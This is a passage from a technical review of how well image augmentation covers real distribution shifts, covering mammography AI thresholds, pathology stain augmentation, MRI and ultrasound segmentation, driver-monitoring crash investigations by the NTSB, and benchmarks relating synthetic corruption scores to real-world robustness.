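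A shift like this can leave the AUC unchanged. Suppose the recall threshold is 0.40, and the model gives a healthy woman a score of 0.35 and a woman with cancer 0.70. If new software adds 0.10 to every score, the ranking stays the same, and so does the AUC. But the healthy woman now scores 0.45 and gets a recall letter.

The Scottish service responded by setting separate thresholds for the old and new software. This brought the recall rate down to 13.0%, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader on the same images. Mia would have caught 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, and the human reader caught 86.1%.

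Google's mammography system had a milder version of the problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on 115,973 past screenings from five British services. Counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, the AI caught 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. In 2023 they ran it at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect anyone's care, using a threshold set on images from 2016. In the first two weeks or so, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. A new threshold cut the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

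The cause is harder to identify than in Scotland. The equipment had changed in seven years, but the women attending may have changed too, and the human readers' results also shifted. In the retrospective data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one, which hints that the equipment played a part.

#### How much the equipment varies

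An augmentation set for mammography would have to imitate a wide range of settings. Mackenzie and colleagues collected data on 498 British machines and found seven models, each with two to seven versions of the operating software in use. Some centres, including all five with Fujifilm machines, had image processing customised to their preferences. On Siemens machines, the X-ray dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard.

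Hospitals rarely keep unprocessed images, so developers usually start with images that the manufacturer's software has already sharpened and smoothed, which removes some detail. Applying a sharpening filter to these images can only approximate the output of a different version of that software.

Augmentation can also easily change images in the opposite direction from the shift linked to errors. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compares results across 28,278 screening mammograms. For each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure, the specificity of a combination of AI models (the share of healthy women it correctly cleared) was 4.5% lower. Radiologists showed no such effect. Higher exposure normally makes an image less grainy, so the usual augmentation of adding noise would imitate lower exposure. The result is an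 association and may partly reflect differences between the women, although the analysis adjusted for several clinical factors.

Some systems perform well despite this variety. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated an AI system replacing one of two human readers on 275,900 mammograms. For every manufacturer and site, the AI and one human together were no worse than two humans by more than a set margin. The simulation did not measure whether augmentation, varied training data or careful thresholds produced this result.

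### Changing the stain on a tissue slide

Pathologists usually colour tissue with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most other material pink. The shades vary with the laboratory's recipe, the age of the dye and the slide scanner. Stain augmentation varies the amount of each dye:

1. Convert the brightness of each pixel to optical density, which is proportional to the amount of dye in the light's path. For each colour channel, OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀), where I₀ is the brightness of clear glass and I is the brightness of the pixel.
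2. Split the density into contributions from the dyes. Each dye absorbs red, green and blue light in known proportions, so this means solving OD = S·c, where the columns of S hold those proportions and c is the list of dye amounts.
3. Change each amount at random: c′ = αc + β, with α close to 1 and β close to 0. Use the same α and β for the whole picture.
4. Convert back to brightness with I′ = I₀ · 10^(−S·c′).

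For example, a spot that lets through half of the red light has a density of 0.30. If all of that density comes from haematoxylin and α is 1.2, the density rises to 0.36 and the spot lets through about 44% of the red light. The nuclei look darker, as though the laboratory had left the slide in the dye longer, while the shapes of the cells stay the same.

Randomly changing the stain in an image usually leaves the label correct, but not for every test. Some laboratories judge breast cancers by how strongly a brown dye marks a protein called HER2, so randomly changing the strength of the stain can make the label wrong.

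Stain augmentation has some of the best evidence of coverage in any field. Camelyon17-WILDS is a benchmark of lymph-node images from five hospitals. A model is trained to detect tumour tissue in images from three of the hospitals and is finally tested on images from another. An ordinary classifier is about 93% accurate on new images from the training hospitals and about 70% accurate on the test hospital. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2023 that random stain changes raised accuracy on the test hospital to about 90%. The augmentation therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost on real images from a hospital new to the model.

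Models trained with augmentation may still encode which hospital an image came from. Pathology foundation models are large networks that learn general features from huge numbers of slides, usually by matching augmented versions of the same image that have been cropped and recoloured differently. In 2025 de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen examined ten of these models. For each image, they took the images that the model treated as most similar and counted how many showed the same type of tissue from another hospital, and how many showed another type of tissue from the same hospital. The first count was larger for only one of the ten models, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, the confusion tended to involve images from the same hospital.

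These two results are compatible. A classifier can ignore which hospital an image came from when that doesn't help with the task, as in a tumour test where every hospital supplies images with and without tumours. If one hospital supplies most cases of a rare cancer, the hospital's traces in the images become a shortcut like the one Zech and colleagues found.

### Stacked changes for MRI, CT and ultrasound

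MRI and ultrasound images differ between hospitals in sharpness, noise, contrast and the position of the patient. BigAug, a method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in 2020, applies up to nine changes to each training scan, one after another:

- three to image quality: sharpening, blurring and noise
- three to intensity: brightness, contrast and a random rescaling of values
- three to shape: rotation, scaling and a smooth warping of the tissue

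Each change has a random strength, and the program skips some changes at random. The models in these experiments outlined organs, so their labels were outlines drawn by experts. When a change alters the shapes in an image, the outlines have to move with them, like the boxes in driving images.

The team trained models on 10 to 32 scans from a single source and tested them on real scans from other sources. The tasks were outlining the prostate and part of the heart on MRI, and another part of the heart on ultrasound. On the new sources, overlap with the expert's outline fell by an average of 39% with conventional augmentation and 11% with BigAug. It fell by 25% with a rival method that used images from the new source to restyle scans. Stacking more changes also worked better than stacking fewer.

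The evidence therefore shows that BigAug covers distribution shifts for these organs and scanner types. The training sets were small, which leaves more room for augmentation to help, and the result may not carry over from outlining organs to finding small tumours.

CT needs tighter limits on brightness changes because its values have a physical meaning, with air at about −1,000 and water at 0 on every well-calibrated scanner. A large random brightness change produces scans that no machine would make. It can also change the correct answer, since doctors often measure emphysema, a lung disease, by the share of the lung with values below −950.

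### Medical corruption benchmarks

MedMNIST-C applies the approach of ImageNet-C to medicine. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig built it in 2024 from 12 medical image datasets covering nine imaging methods. They left out ImageNet-C's snow and frost and chose distortions to suit each method, such as speckle for ultrasound and air bubbles for tissue slides, applying them at several severities. They also offered the distortions as training augmentations, which made models more robust to the benchmark.

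That gain concerns artificial bubbles and speckle, so the coverage is in name only. The benchmark can still reveal a weakness with little effort. A mammography developer who slightly sharpened the test images before release might have noticed the recall rate rising. Average accuracy might not have shown the problem, because the harm came from scores crossing a threshold.

### Generated patients

Filters alter images of patients already in the data, but a diffusion model can generate an image of a patient who does not exist. The developer trains the model on real images labelled with the diagnosis and, where available, details such as the hospital or the patient's sex. The developer then requests combinations of these labels that are rare in the real data and trains a classifier on the real and generated images together.

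Generated images could weaken a shortcut. If nearly all pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai, the developer can generate pneumonia X-rays in the style of the NIH's until both hospitals have the same rate of pneumonia. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that generated images improved classifiers for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The classifiers also improved on real images from outside the training sources, and accuracy improved particularly for under-represented groups.

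As with rare driving scenes, the method is weakest where real examples are scarce. A generator trained on very few NIH pneumonia cases may produce an image of a healthy lung labeled as pneumonia, which a radiologist can catch by checking a sample. It may also combine the general look of NIH images with pneumonia as it appears at Mount Sinai. That mistake is harder to spot because the image may look convincing.

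### Failures that more varied images do not fix

**Prevalence and thresholds.** Stain and scanner augmentation can keep a model's ranking of patients intact, but someone still has to choose the score at which a patient needs follow-up. That threshold depends on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the clinic can handle. Both mammography services needed local data to set the threshold. Kelly and colleagues also found that recall rates varied widely from week to week, which makes it hard to tell a real shift from chance when fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer that screening detects.

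**Patient mix.** Altering copies of a patient's scan adds no new patients to the dataset. Kelly and colleagues saw no systematic differences between demographic groups, but some groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with a plausible range from 16 points below to no difference. Augmentation would not narrow that range, which depends on the number of real women with cancer in the test.

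A diagnostic model can't recover a lesion that is missing from the scan it receives, however varied its training was. Lesions can be lost when hospitals use AI to build or clean up the scan itself, as they increasingly do. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) shows a brain scan with an artificial lesion added. When the scanner collected an eighth of the usual data, the lesion disappeared, but the AI-built image still looked good enough for diagnosis. The paper also describes a CT comparison in which readers found 159 of 161 liver lesions on standard scans and 136 on AI-built scans made with less radiation, though they had rated the AI-built scans as better images. The lower dose may explain some or all of the missed lesions.

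**Clinical workflow.** In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second human reader with AI cut total reading time by 32%, but 60% more cases needed a further decision. A clinic without the staff for those decisions could face longer delays even if the model works as intended.

### The cases side by side

"None shown" means the same as in the driving table. The stain and organ-outlining rows come from experiments, and the others come from incident records, clinics or hospital data.

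| Case | What failed | Kind of shift | Nominal coverage | Demonstrated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography machine in MAUDE | Moving parts, overheating and aborted scans | Non-shift cause | None | Not applicable |
| Home heart monitor | Users took a normal rhythm to rule out a heart attack | Non-shift cause | None | Not applicable |
| Chest X-rays for pneumonia | The model used the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis | Prevalence shift, with a shortcut | Partial from filters; equal disease rates or generated patients address the link itself | None shown for filters; equal rates gave consistent results at a third hospital |
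| Eye photographs in Thailand | The system rejected more than a fifth of the images | Appearance shift, probable; slow internet was a non-shift cause | Brightness, noise and blur, if the detail survives | None shown |
| Scottish mammography | A software upgrade roughly tripled the AI's recall rate | Appearance shift | Changes of sharpness and contrast, approximately | None shown; new thresholds reduced recalls |
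| London mammography | A threshold based on 2016 images recalled too many women in 2023 | Cannot tell; appearance shift and patient mix, both possible | Partial, for the equipment | None shown; a new threshold reduced recalls |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | Accuracy fell from about 93% to 70% | Appearance shift, probable | Stain changes | Yes: accuracy of about 90% at the new hospital |
| Organ outlines on MRI and ultrasound | Overlap with expert outlines fell by 39% on new sources | Appearance shift, probable; patient mix, possible | Stacked changes of quality, intensity and shape | Yes: the fall was 11% |
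| AI-built, low-dose CT | Readers missed more liver lesions | Cannot tell; lost information, probable | None if the lesion is missing | Not applicable |

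## Comparing the lists for driver monitoring

A driver monitoring system (DMS) can classify every picture of a driver correctly and still not warn someone who has stopped watching the road. The weak point in a fatal crash in San Antonio in February 2024 was a timer, and in another in Philadelphia eight days later it was probably a phone that the camera could barely see. Augmentation for these systems mostly alters single pictures of faces and eyes, so it would have exposed neither problem. It targets failures on unfamiliar people, cameras and lighting, which can be severe in tests on new datasets.

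### From camera image to alert

A typical system works in six steps:

1. A camera near the steering wheel or mirror films the driver, often in infrared light so that it works at night.
2. Software finds the face and marks points on it, called landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the eyelids.
3. A model uses the landmarks, or a cropped picture of the eyes, to estimate where the driver is looking and whether the eyes are open.
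4. The system assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell.
5. A timer or similar rule tracks the results from one picture to the next.
6. When the rule reaches its limit, the car alerts the driver.

Changing the training images can improve steps 2 to 4. Step 1 depends on the hardware, and steps 5 and 6 depend on rules that engineers write.

Some systems don't use gaze zones. The system in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) sorts each picture into one of 17 behaviours, such as yawning or texting with the left hand. It raises an alert only if the same behaviour has a probability of at least 0.75 in 20 pictures in a row, which takes about a second. This prevents false alarms from brief gestures, but it makes accuracy on single pictures a poor guide to the accuracy of the alerts. If a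 model clears the threshold in 95% of pictures and its misses are independent, it clears any given run of 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real misses tend to cluster, though, and a long distraction gives the system more chances to raise an alert.

For drowsiness, many systems measure how open the eyes are. The eye aspect ratio (EAR) uses six landmarks, two at the corners of the eye and two on each lid:

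EAR = (h₁ + h₂) / 2w

Here h₁ and h₂ are the distances between the lids at two places and w is the width of the eye. If two alert drivers have eyes 30 mm wide, with lids 12 mm apart in one and 6 mm apart in the other, their ratios are about 0.40 and 0.20. A system that treats any ratio below 0.22 as a closed eye would classify the second driver as asleep.

In July 2022 the Chinese car reviewer Chang Yan complained of this kind of error on the road, saying that an XPeng car had classified him as falling asleep because his eyes are small. One remedy is to set the threshold for each driver, as in *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026). If each threshold is half the driver's normal ratio, the thresholds in the example become 0.20 and 0.10, and both drivers are classified as awake.

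Augmentation is a less direct remedy. A developer could squeeze pictures of open eyes vertically and keep the label "open", but an eye squeezed far enough looks like a closing eye, so the label becomes wrong.

### The variation in datasets and safety ratings

Public datasets contain a fair range of drivers and conditions, though often in artificial settings. *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025) describes NTHU-DDD, which has 66,521 images of 36 people of various ethnicities, with and without glasses or sunglasses, in day and night lighting. The participants sat in a chair, played a driving game, and acted out yawning, slow blinking and falling asleep. About 54% of the images show drowsiness, far more than a car's camera would normally record, so there is a prevalence shift when a model trained on them is used on the road.

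Other collections vary the equipment. Drive&Act has over 12 hours of colour, infrared and depth video from five camera positions. According to *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026), DMD offers the same three kinds of recording for studying attention and alertness. Ahsani and Khalaj used about 800,000 images, partly proprietary, with hats, face masks, reflections and several types of vehicle. They turned off mirror flips during training because their labels distinguish a phone in the left hand from one in the right.

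Synthetic images can fill some gaps. Programs such as UnityEyes 2 render artificial eyes, and *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) proposes a measure of eyelid angle for augmentation as well as for detecting drowsiness. With a rendered face, a developer can set the eyelids, gaze, glasses and lighting separately. Rendering suits drowsiness well because it produces images without anyone having to fall asleep while driving. But the rendered eyelids have to move like a tired person's, and only a test on real drivers can show whether they do.

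Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) is the most detailed public list of conditions for new cars in Europe. Euro NCAP is a consumer safety-rating programme, so a car that misses these requirements loses points but can still go on sale. Some conditions are pass requirements, meaning the monitoring system must keep working in them. In others, it may stop working if it notifies the driver within ten seconds.

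| Variation | System must work | System may stop if it tells the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Ages from about 16 to 80; both sexes; heights from small women to large men; all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale; eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm | |
| Lighting | From bright daylight (100,000 lux) to night (1 lux) | |
| Eyewear | Clear glasses, including ones with thick rims | Sunglasses that let through less than 15% of the light |
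| Face and hair | Face masks; short and long beards | Hats and caps; a fringe over the eyes; thick eyelash make-up |
| Hands and behaviour | Talking | One hand at the top of the steering wheel |

The percentage for sunglasses refers to the light the camera uses, so glasses that look black to a passenger may be clear enough for an infrared camera. The protocol requires clear glasses to let through more than 70% of the light, and it sets no requirement for lenses that let through between 15% and 70%. For eating, laughing or rubbing the eyes, the manufacturer only has to describe any effect on the system.

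Manufacturers submit a dossier showing that they meet these requirements, and laboratories check a sample. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask, chosen at random, in each warning or intervention test. The track tests exclude rain, strong shadows and driving towards or away from direct sun. They therefore do not cover a driver whose face is half lit by a low sun, although a separate drive on public roads might.

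### A timer that kept restarting

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a San Antonio freeway, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was distracted, probably by navigation directions on the central screen.

BlueCruise treats only the windscreen as an attentive gaze zone. If the driver looks elsewhere for 5 seconds, the system gives an alert. If the driver still doesn't look back, more urgent alerts follow, and eventually the car brakes. But even a 0.2-second look at the road resets the timer. The table applies this rule to the driver's last 5 seconds.

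| Gaze | Duration | 5-second timer afterwards | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The timer never got past 1.6 seconds. The driver spent 80% of the time looking at the screen, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. He could have continued like this indefinitely without an alert.

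Euro NCAP also counts repeated short glances. Its standard rule requires a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. In the NTSB's account of the 2025 version, only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. If the driver had repeated the pattern in the table, this rule would have required a warning after 12.4 seconds.

The rule would probably have produced one in the actual crash too. The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit. That estimate adds the 4 seconds above to two earlier spells of 5 to 8 seconds each, both of which triggered Ford's alert. It is slightly too high for that window, because the first alert came 29 seconds before impact and most of the spell before it falls outside the 30 seconds. But both spells fall within the 30 seconds before the second alert, which came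 8 seconds before impact, and they add up to 10 to 16 seconds. He may have looked at the road for 2 seconds between them, though, which would have reset the count.

Another warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver was looking at the screen again within about three seconds of the last alert. But a system that still classed him as distracted could also have made the car's collision warning or emergency braking react earlier. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that do this at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver. A car at 75 mph travels about 7 metres in that time. Reacting earlier helps only if the car detects the obstacle, though, and the Ford's emergency braking did not respond to the Honda.

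The July 2026 protocol is also less strict about resets than the 2-second figure suggests. A reset requires the driver's attention to return for long enough to take in the road situation, and the protocol accepts alternative detection strategies. Each manufacturer declares its own reset time, and the Euro NCAP test driver keeps each look at the road shorter than that. If a manufacturer declared 0.3 seconds and the reviewers accepted it, a car could pass and still miss the San Antonio pattern.

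In the terms used for the other fields, this is a non-shift cause. The system's record shows that it assigned the driver's gaze to the right zones, so the failure came from the rule rather than from perception. Adding noise, shadows or sunglasses to the pictures would test whether the system still recognised a look at the screen, but the timer would still reset. A developer could have exposed the flaw without pictures by feeding the timer made-up sequences of glances.

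### A phone in line with the road

In the Philadelphia crash on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. It hit a stopped car and pushed it into a second one, and the drivers of those two cars died. The Mach-E had alerted its driver once, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the system recorded her as looking at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence.

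A picture from the driver-facing camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, suggests otherwise. The driver's left hand is near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object with a straight lower edge. Most of the object is out of view. The camera is mounted on the steering column and points at her face, so it doesn't capture the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

In November 2024 the NTSB reconstructed the scene in a parked Mach-E. Investigators adjusted the seat and steering column until the camera's view matched the crash picture, and a volunteer held a phone where the object had been. He looked at the phone and at markers on and just below the windscreen while Ford's equipment displayed the zone the system selected. Investigators placed the markers at least 2.6 inches from the edge of the windscreen zone because the system's gaze estimate can be off by up to 4.1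 degrees.

| Where the volunteer looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the wheel, or the phone in front of it | Instruments | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Windscreen, left and right | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Switched between the two | Instruments |

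The system was wrong about the phone in both positions but right about nearly everything else. In a sense it measured the direction of gaze correctly, since a line from the volunteer's eyes through the phone would have reached the windscreen, but it could not detect that his gaze stopped at the phone.

Investigators never had access to the driver's phone, and the reconstruction used only one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver. The reconstruction shows that the driver could have used a phone without triggering an alert. Together with the picture and her lack of reaction, it makes phone use likely but not certain.

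The most probable code is a non-shift cause, because the camera was in the wrong place to see the phone. Varying the driver's face, skin tone or glasses would not bring the phone into view. Content shift is also arguable, because the lower edge of the object and the thumb around it were visible. A developer could generate cabin images with phones similarly cut off and train a phone detector on them. BlueCruise's camera system monitored only gaze and head position, so it would first have needed such a detector.

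The 2026 ratings might not catch this failure either. Euro NCAP tests phones held at several points around the wheel and in front of the windscreen. But the windscreen test excludes the central part of the driver's view, close to where the Philadelphia driver appears to have held her phone.

She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal standard of 0.08. Ford's camera system was not designed to detect impairment or drowsiness. A separate Ford feature checks steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering manually. More varied images would not add the missing function to the camera system. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* also notes that some states, such as stress or reduced readiness, may not be visible at all.

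The NTSB recommended that Ford's new systems warn about accumulated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. None of these changes addresses unusual faces. The system tracked the San Antonio driver's gaze even though he wore glasses.

### New faces, cameras and datasets

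Tests on unfamiliar data reveal the failures that augmentation is meant to prevent. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Beyond aggregate scores*, trained six small models to tell open eyes from closed ones, using near-infrared images from the MRL Eye dataset. The augmentations included mirror flips, small rotations, changes in brightness and contrast, and occasional conversion to greyscale. Florez-Zela then tested the models, without further training, on RT-BENE, a set of recordings made in natural settings.

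The main score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and 1 is perfect. The six models scored between 0.957 and 0.979 on new people from MRL Eye, but between 0.207 and 0.777 on RT-BENE. The model that did best on MRL Eye fell from 0.979 to 0.603. The table shows three of the models and includes balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on open eyes and the accuracy on closed or blinking eyes.

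| Model | Macro-F1, MRL Eye | Macro-F1, RT-BENE | Balanced accuracy, MRL Eye | Balanced accuracy, RT-BENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | 0.777 | 0.984 | 0.923 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.963 | 0.555 | 0.953 | 0.821 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.207 | 0.942 | 0.589 |

For DeiT-Tiny, much of the fall in macro-F1 comes from prevalence shift. It missed 10% of blinks and mistook 5% of open eyes for blinks, but because blinks make up only 4% of the RT-BENE frames, about 57% of its blink detections were false. With equal numbers of blinks and open eyes, the same error rates would give a macro-F1 of about 0.92. ShuffleNetV2's problem is more basic, because it labelled 81% of open eyes as blinks. In a car, it would raise constant false alarms unless a later rule filtered them out.

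The rest of the drop could come from the different cameras, lighting, head positions, people or labels in RT-BENE and MRL Eye. MRL Eye labels mark closed eyes and RT-BENE labels mark blinks, so a half-shut eye could get a different label in each.

Colour was an easy appearance shift to isolate. Removing it from a subset of the RT-BENE recordings raised MobileNetV3-Large's score from 0.547 to 0.776, but DeiT-Tiny's only from 0.744 to 0.759. Colour had evidently reduced MobileNetV3-Large's performance, even though some of its training pictures had been converted to greyscale.

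Training on real RT-BENE pictures of other people clearly helped three of the six models. ShuffleNetV2 gained the most, 0.481, but it also missed more blinks than before. The changes for the other three were too small or uncertain to count as improvements.

Results on artificial distortions were also mixed. Mild random noise made MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 label every open eye as closed, but all six models scored at least 0.928 under the strongest brightness change. Training had included brightness changes but no noise, which fits the earlier finding that augmentation helps most with distortions it resembles. But Florez-Zela did not train the models without augmentation, so the benchmark can't show how much augmentation helped. The benchmark also left out reflections and covered eyes, so it provides no evidence on sunglasses or on infrared glare from spectacle lenses. Augmentation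 could add bright spots to the lenses, but a spot that hides the pupil removes the information the model needs.

Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci (2025), in *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System*, studied a change of camera position and sensor together. They trained a model to ignore the viewpoint, using infrared video of the same activities from three positions, and then adapted it to unlabelled colour video. On Drive&Act this improved accuracy on colour video by almost 50% over a method that learned only from the different viewpoints, but by at most 5% over methods that only adapted to the new sensor. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from real recordings made with the new sensor, which a developer may be able to collect cheaply since they need no labels.

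A new vehicle changes the camera's position, the background and often the driver. Ahsani and Khalaj tested on drivers and vehicles that were not used in training, which is a good test of whether a system works in an unfamiliar cabin. Because the driver and vehicle change together, a lower score could not be traced to either one. In trials in real cars, they measured the system's speed and described qualitatively how stable the alerts were.

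### Why crash records say little about misread faces

There is little public evidence of driver monitoring failures, partly because of how the systems store data. Ford's module saves a record only while BlueCruise is on and only after a trigger such as a severe impact or hard braking. There is no such record when a system wrongly warns an alert driver with small eyes or misses closed eyes on an empty road. The NTSB found that crash reports are incomplete too.

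Crash records therefore over-represent failures like the two above, in which a driver looked away and hit something. They can't show that failures caused by misread eyes or glare are rare. Chang Yan's complaint is known only because he published it.

Some older crashes involved cars that did not check the driver's gaze. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, so better face images would have made no difference. The NTSB reports that the car detected force for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

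### The cases side by side

"None shown" means the same as in the earlier tables. The last two rows come from experiments.

| Case | What failed | Kind of shift | Nominal coverage | Demonstrated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio: repeated glances at the screen | Brief looks at the road kept resetting the timer | Non-shift cause | None from image changes; made-up glance sequences could test the rule | Not applicable |
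| Philadelphia: phone in line with the road, likely | The system took a look at the phone for a look at the road | Non-shift cause, probable; content shift, possible | None from changes to the face; generated images could train a separate phone detector | None shown |
| Philadelphia: alcohol | The system was not designed to detect impairment | Non-shift cause | None | Not applicable |
| XPeng: driver with small eyes | The car judged an alert driver to be falling asleep, by his account | Content shift, possible; a fixed threshold, also possible | Squeezed or rendered eyes, within limits | None shown |
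| Eye-state models on a new dataset | Macro-F1 fell from at least 0.957 to between 0.207 and 0.777 | Appearance, content and prevalence shift, with a change in labels | Partial: brightness, contrast, rotation and greyscale | None shown; real data from the new set clearly helped three of six models |
| Driver activity, infrared to colour video | Learning from several viewpoints was not enough for a new sensor | Appearance shift | Partial, from colour and contrast changes | None shown; unlabelled video from the new sensor helped |

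## Testing whether scores on generated variation predict scores on real data

Scores on artificial distortions predict fairly well which of several models will do best on real shifted data, but they are poor at predicting how many mistakes each will make there. Their usefulness also depends a good deal on the condition being simulated. In driving scenes, models that handle artificial snow well also tend to handle real snow well, but results on artificial fog are of little use for predicting performance in real fog. Many of the driving and driver-monitoring cases above have no public test on real examples, and developers could fill those gaps cheaply if artificial scores could stand in for real ones.

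### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

The basic check is to score many models on both artificial distortions and real images of the shift, then calculate the correlation r between the two lists of scores. An r of 1 means the scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

The trouble is that good models tend to do well on everything. Suppose a developer tests three models, A, B and C, then retrains C with artificial fog and tests it again (the numbers are invented):

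| Model | Ordinary photos | Artificial fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| C, retrained with artificial fog | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The 0.94 correlation between the two fog columns comes from differences in general quality among A, B and C, so it is not strong support for the artificial test. Retraining raised the score on artificial fog by 10 points but did not raise the score on real fog.

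Taori and colleagues dealt with this by defining effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Here acc_standard(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, and acc_shifted(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a model with the same standard accuracy as f but no special robustness training. To find β, the team converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, and then fitted a straight line to the results from 78 such models.

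In the invented example, models A to C give β(x) = x − 30 for real fog and x − 20 for artificial fog. The retrained model has an effective robustness of 80 − 70 = 10 points on artificial fog and 60 − 60 = 0 on real fog, so the gain on artificial fog did not transfer to real fog.

Comparing models only by their accuracy on shifted data can also be misleading. In an example from the same paper, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 percentage points while the first lost only 5.

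A positive ρ doesn't make a technique useful, because the technique may lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is added to a model:

τ = acc_shifted(with the technique) − acc_shifted(without it)

Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes chosen to fool the model. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, ResNet-50 models trained this way had an average ρ of 4.3 points, meaning they did better than their reduced accuracy predicted. But their average τ was −8.5 points, meaning they did worse than the models they started from. An augmentation has been shown to cover a condition only if τ is positive on real examples of that condition.

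### The dispute over ImageNet classifiers

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. They compared the models' average robustness to many types of artificial corruption with their effective robustness on real images. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected using the original test set's procedure. It was −0.01 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and 0.61 and 0.52 for two sets of video frames.

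They concluded that an average over many corruptions did not reliably measure natural robustness, but left open whether particular corruptions might do better. Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the more predictive ones. But models trained on brightness changes or blur gained little effective robustness on the new photographs, so a distortion can be useful for testing even if training on it doesn't help much.

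In one exception, training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on one of the video sets by 6.3 points, perhaps because video frames are also compressed. In another, combining AugMix and DeepAugment reduced errors on paintings and embroideries, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. But only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several real shifts, and the gains were small.

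A year later, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argued that the choice of distortions was part of the problem. A benchmark with four kinds of noise and one colour change mostly measures resistance to noise. To find overlapping distortions, they trained a network on each of 40 distortions and tested it on the others. They counted two distortions as overlapping if training on either one helped with the other. This produced six groups, most of them easy to recognise, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions.

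They then drew 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs. For 21 models, they correlated the accuracy drop on each benchmark with the drop on five sets of real images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them.

| Groups included | Distortions per group | Total distortions | Average correlation with the five real sets |
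|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Spreading six distortions over more groups raised the correlation. With 12 distortions, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680 when the researchers swapped distortions so that some groups had many more than others.

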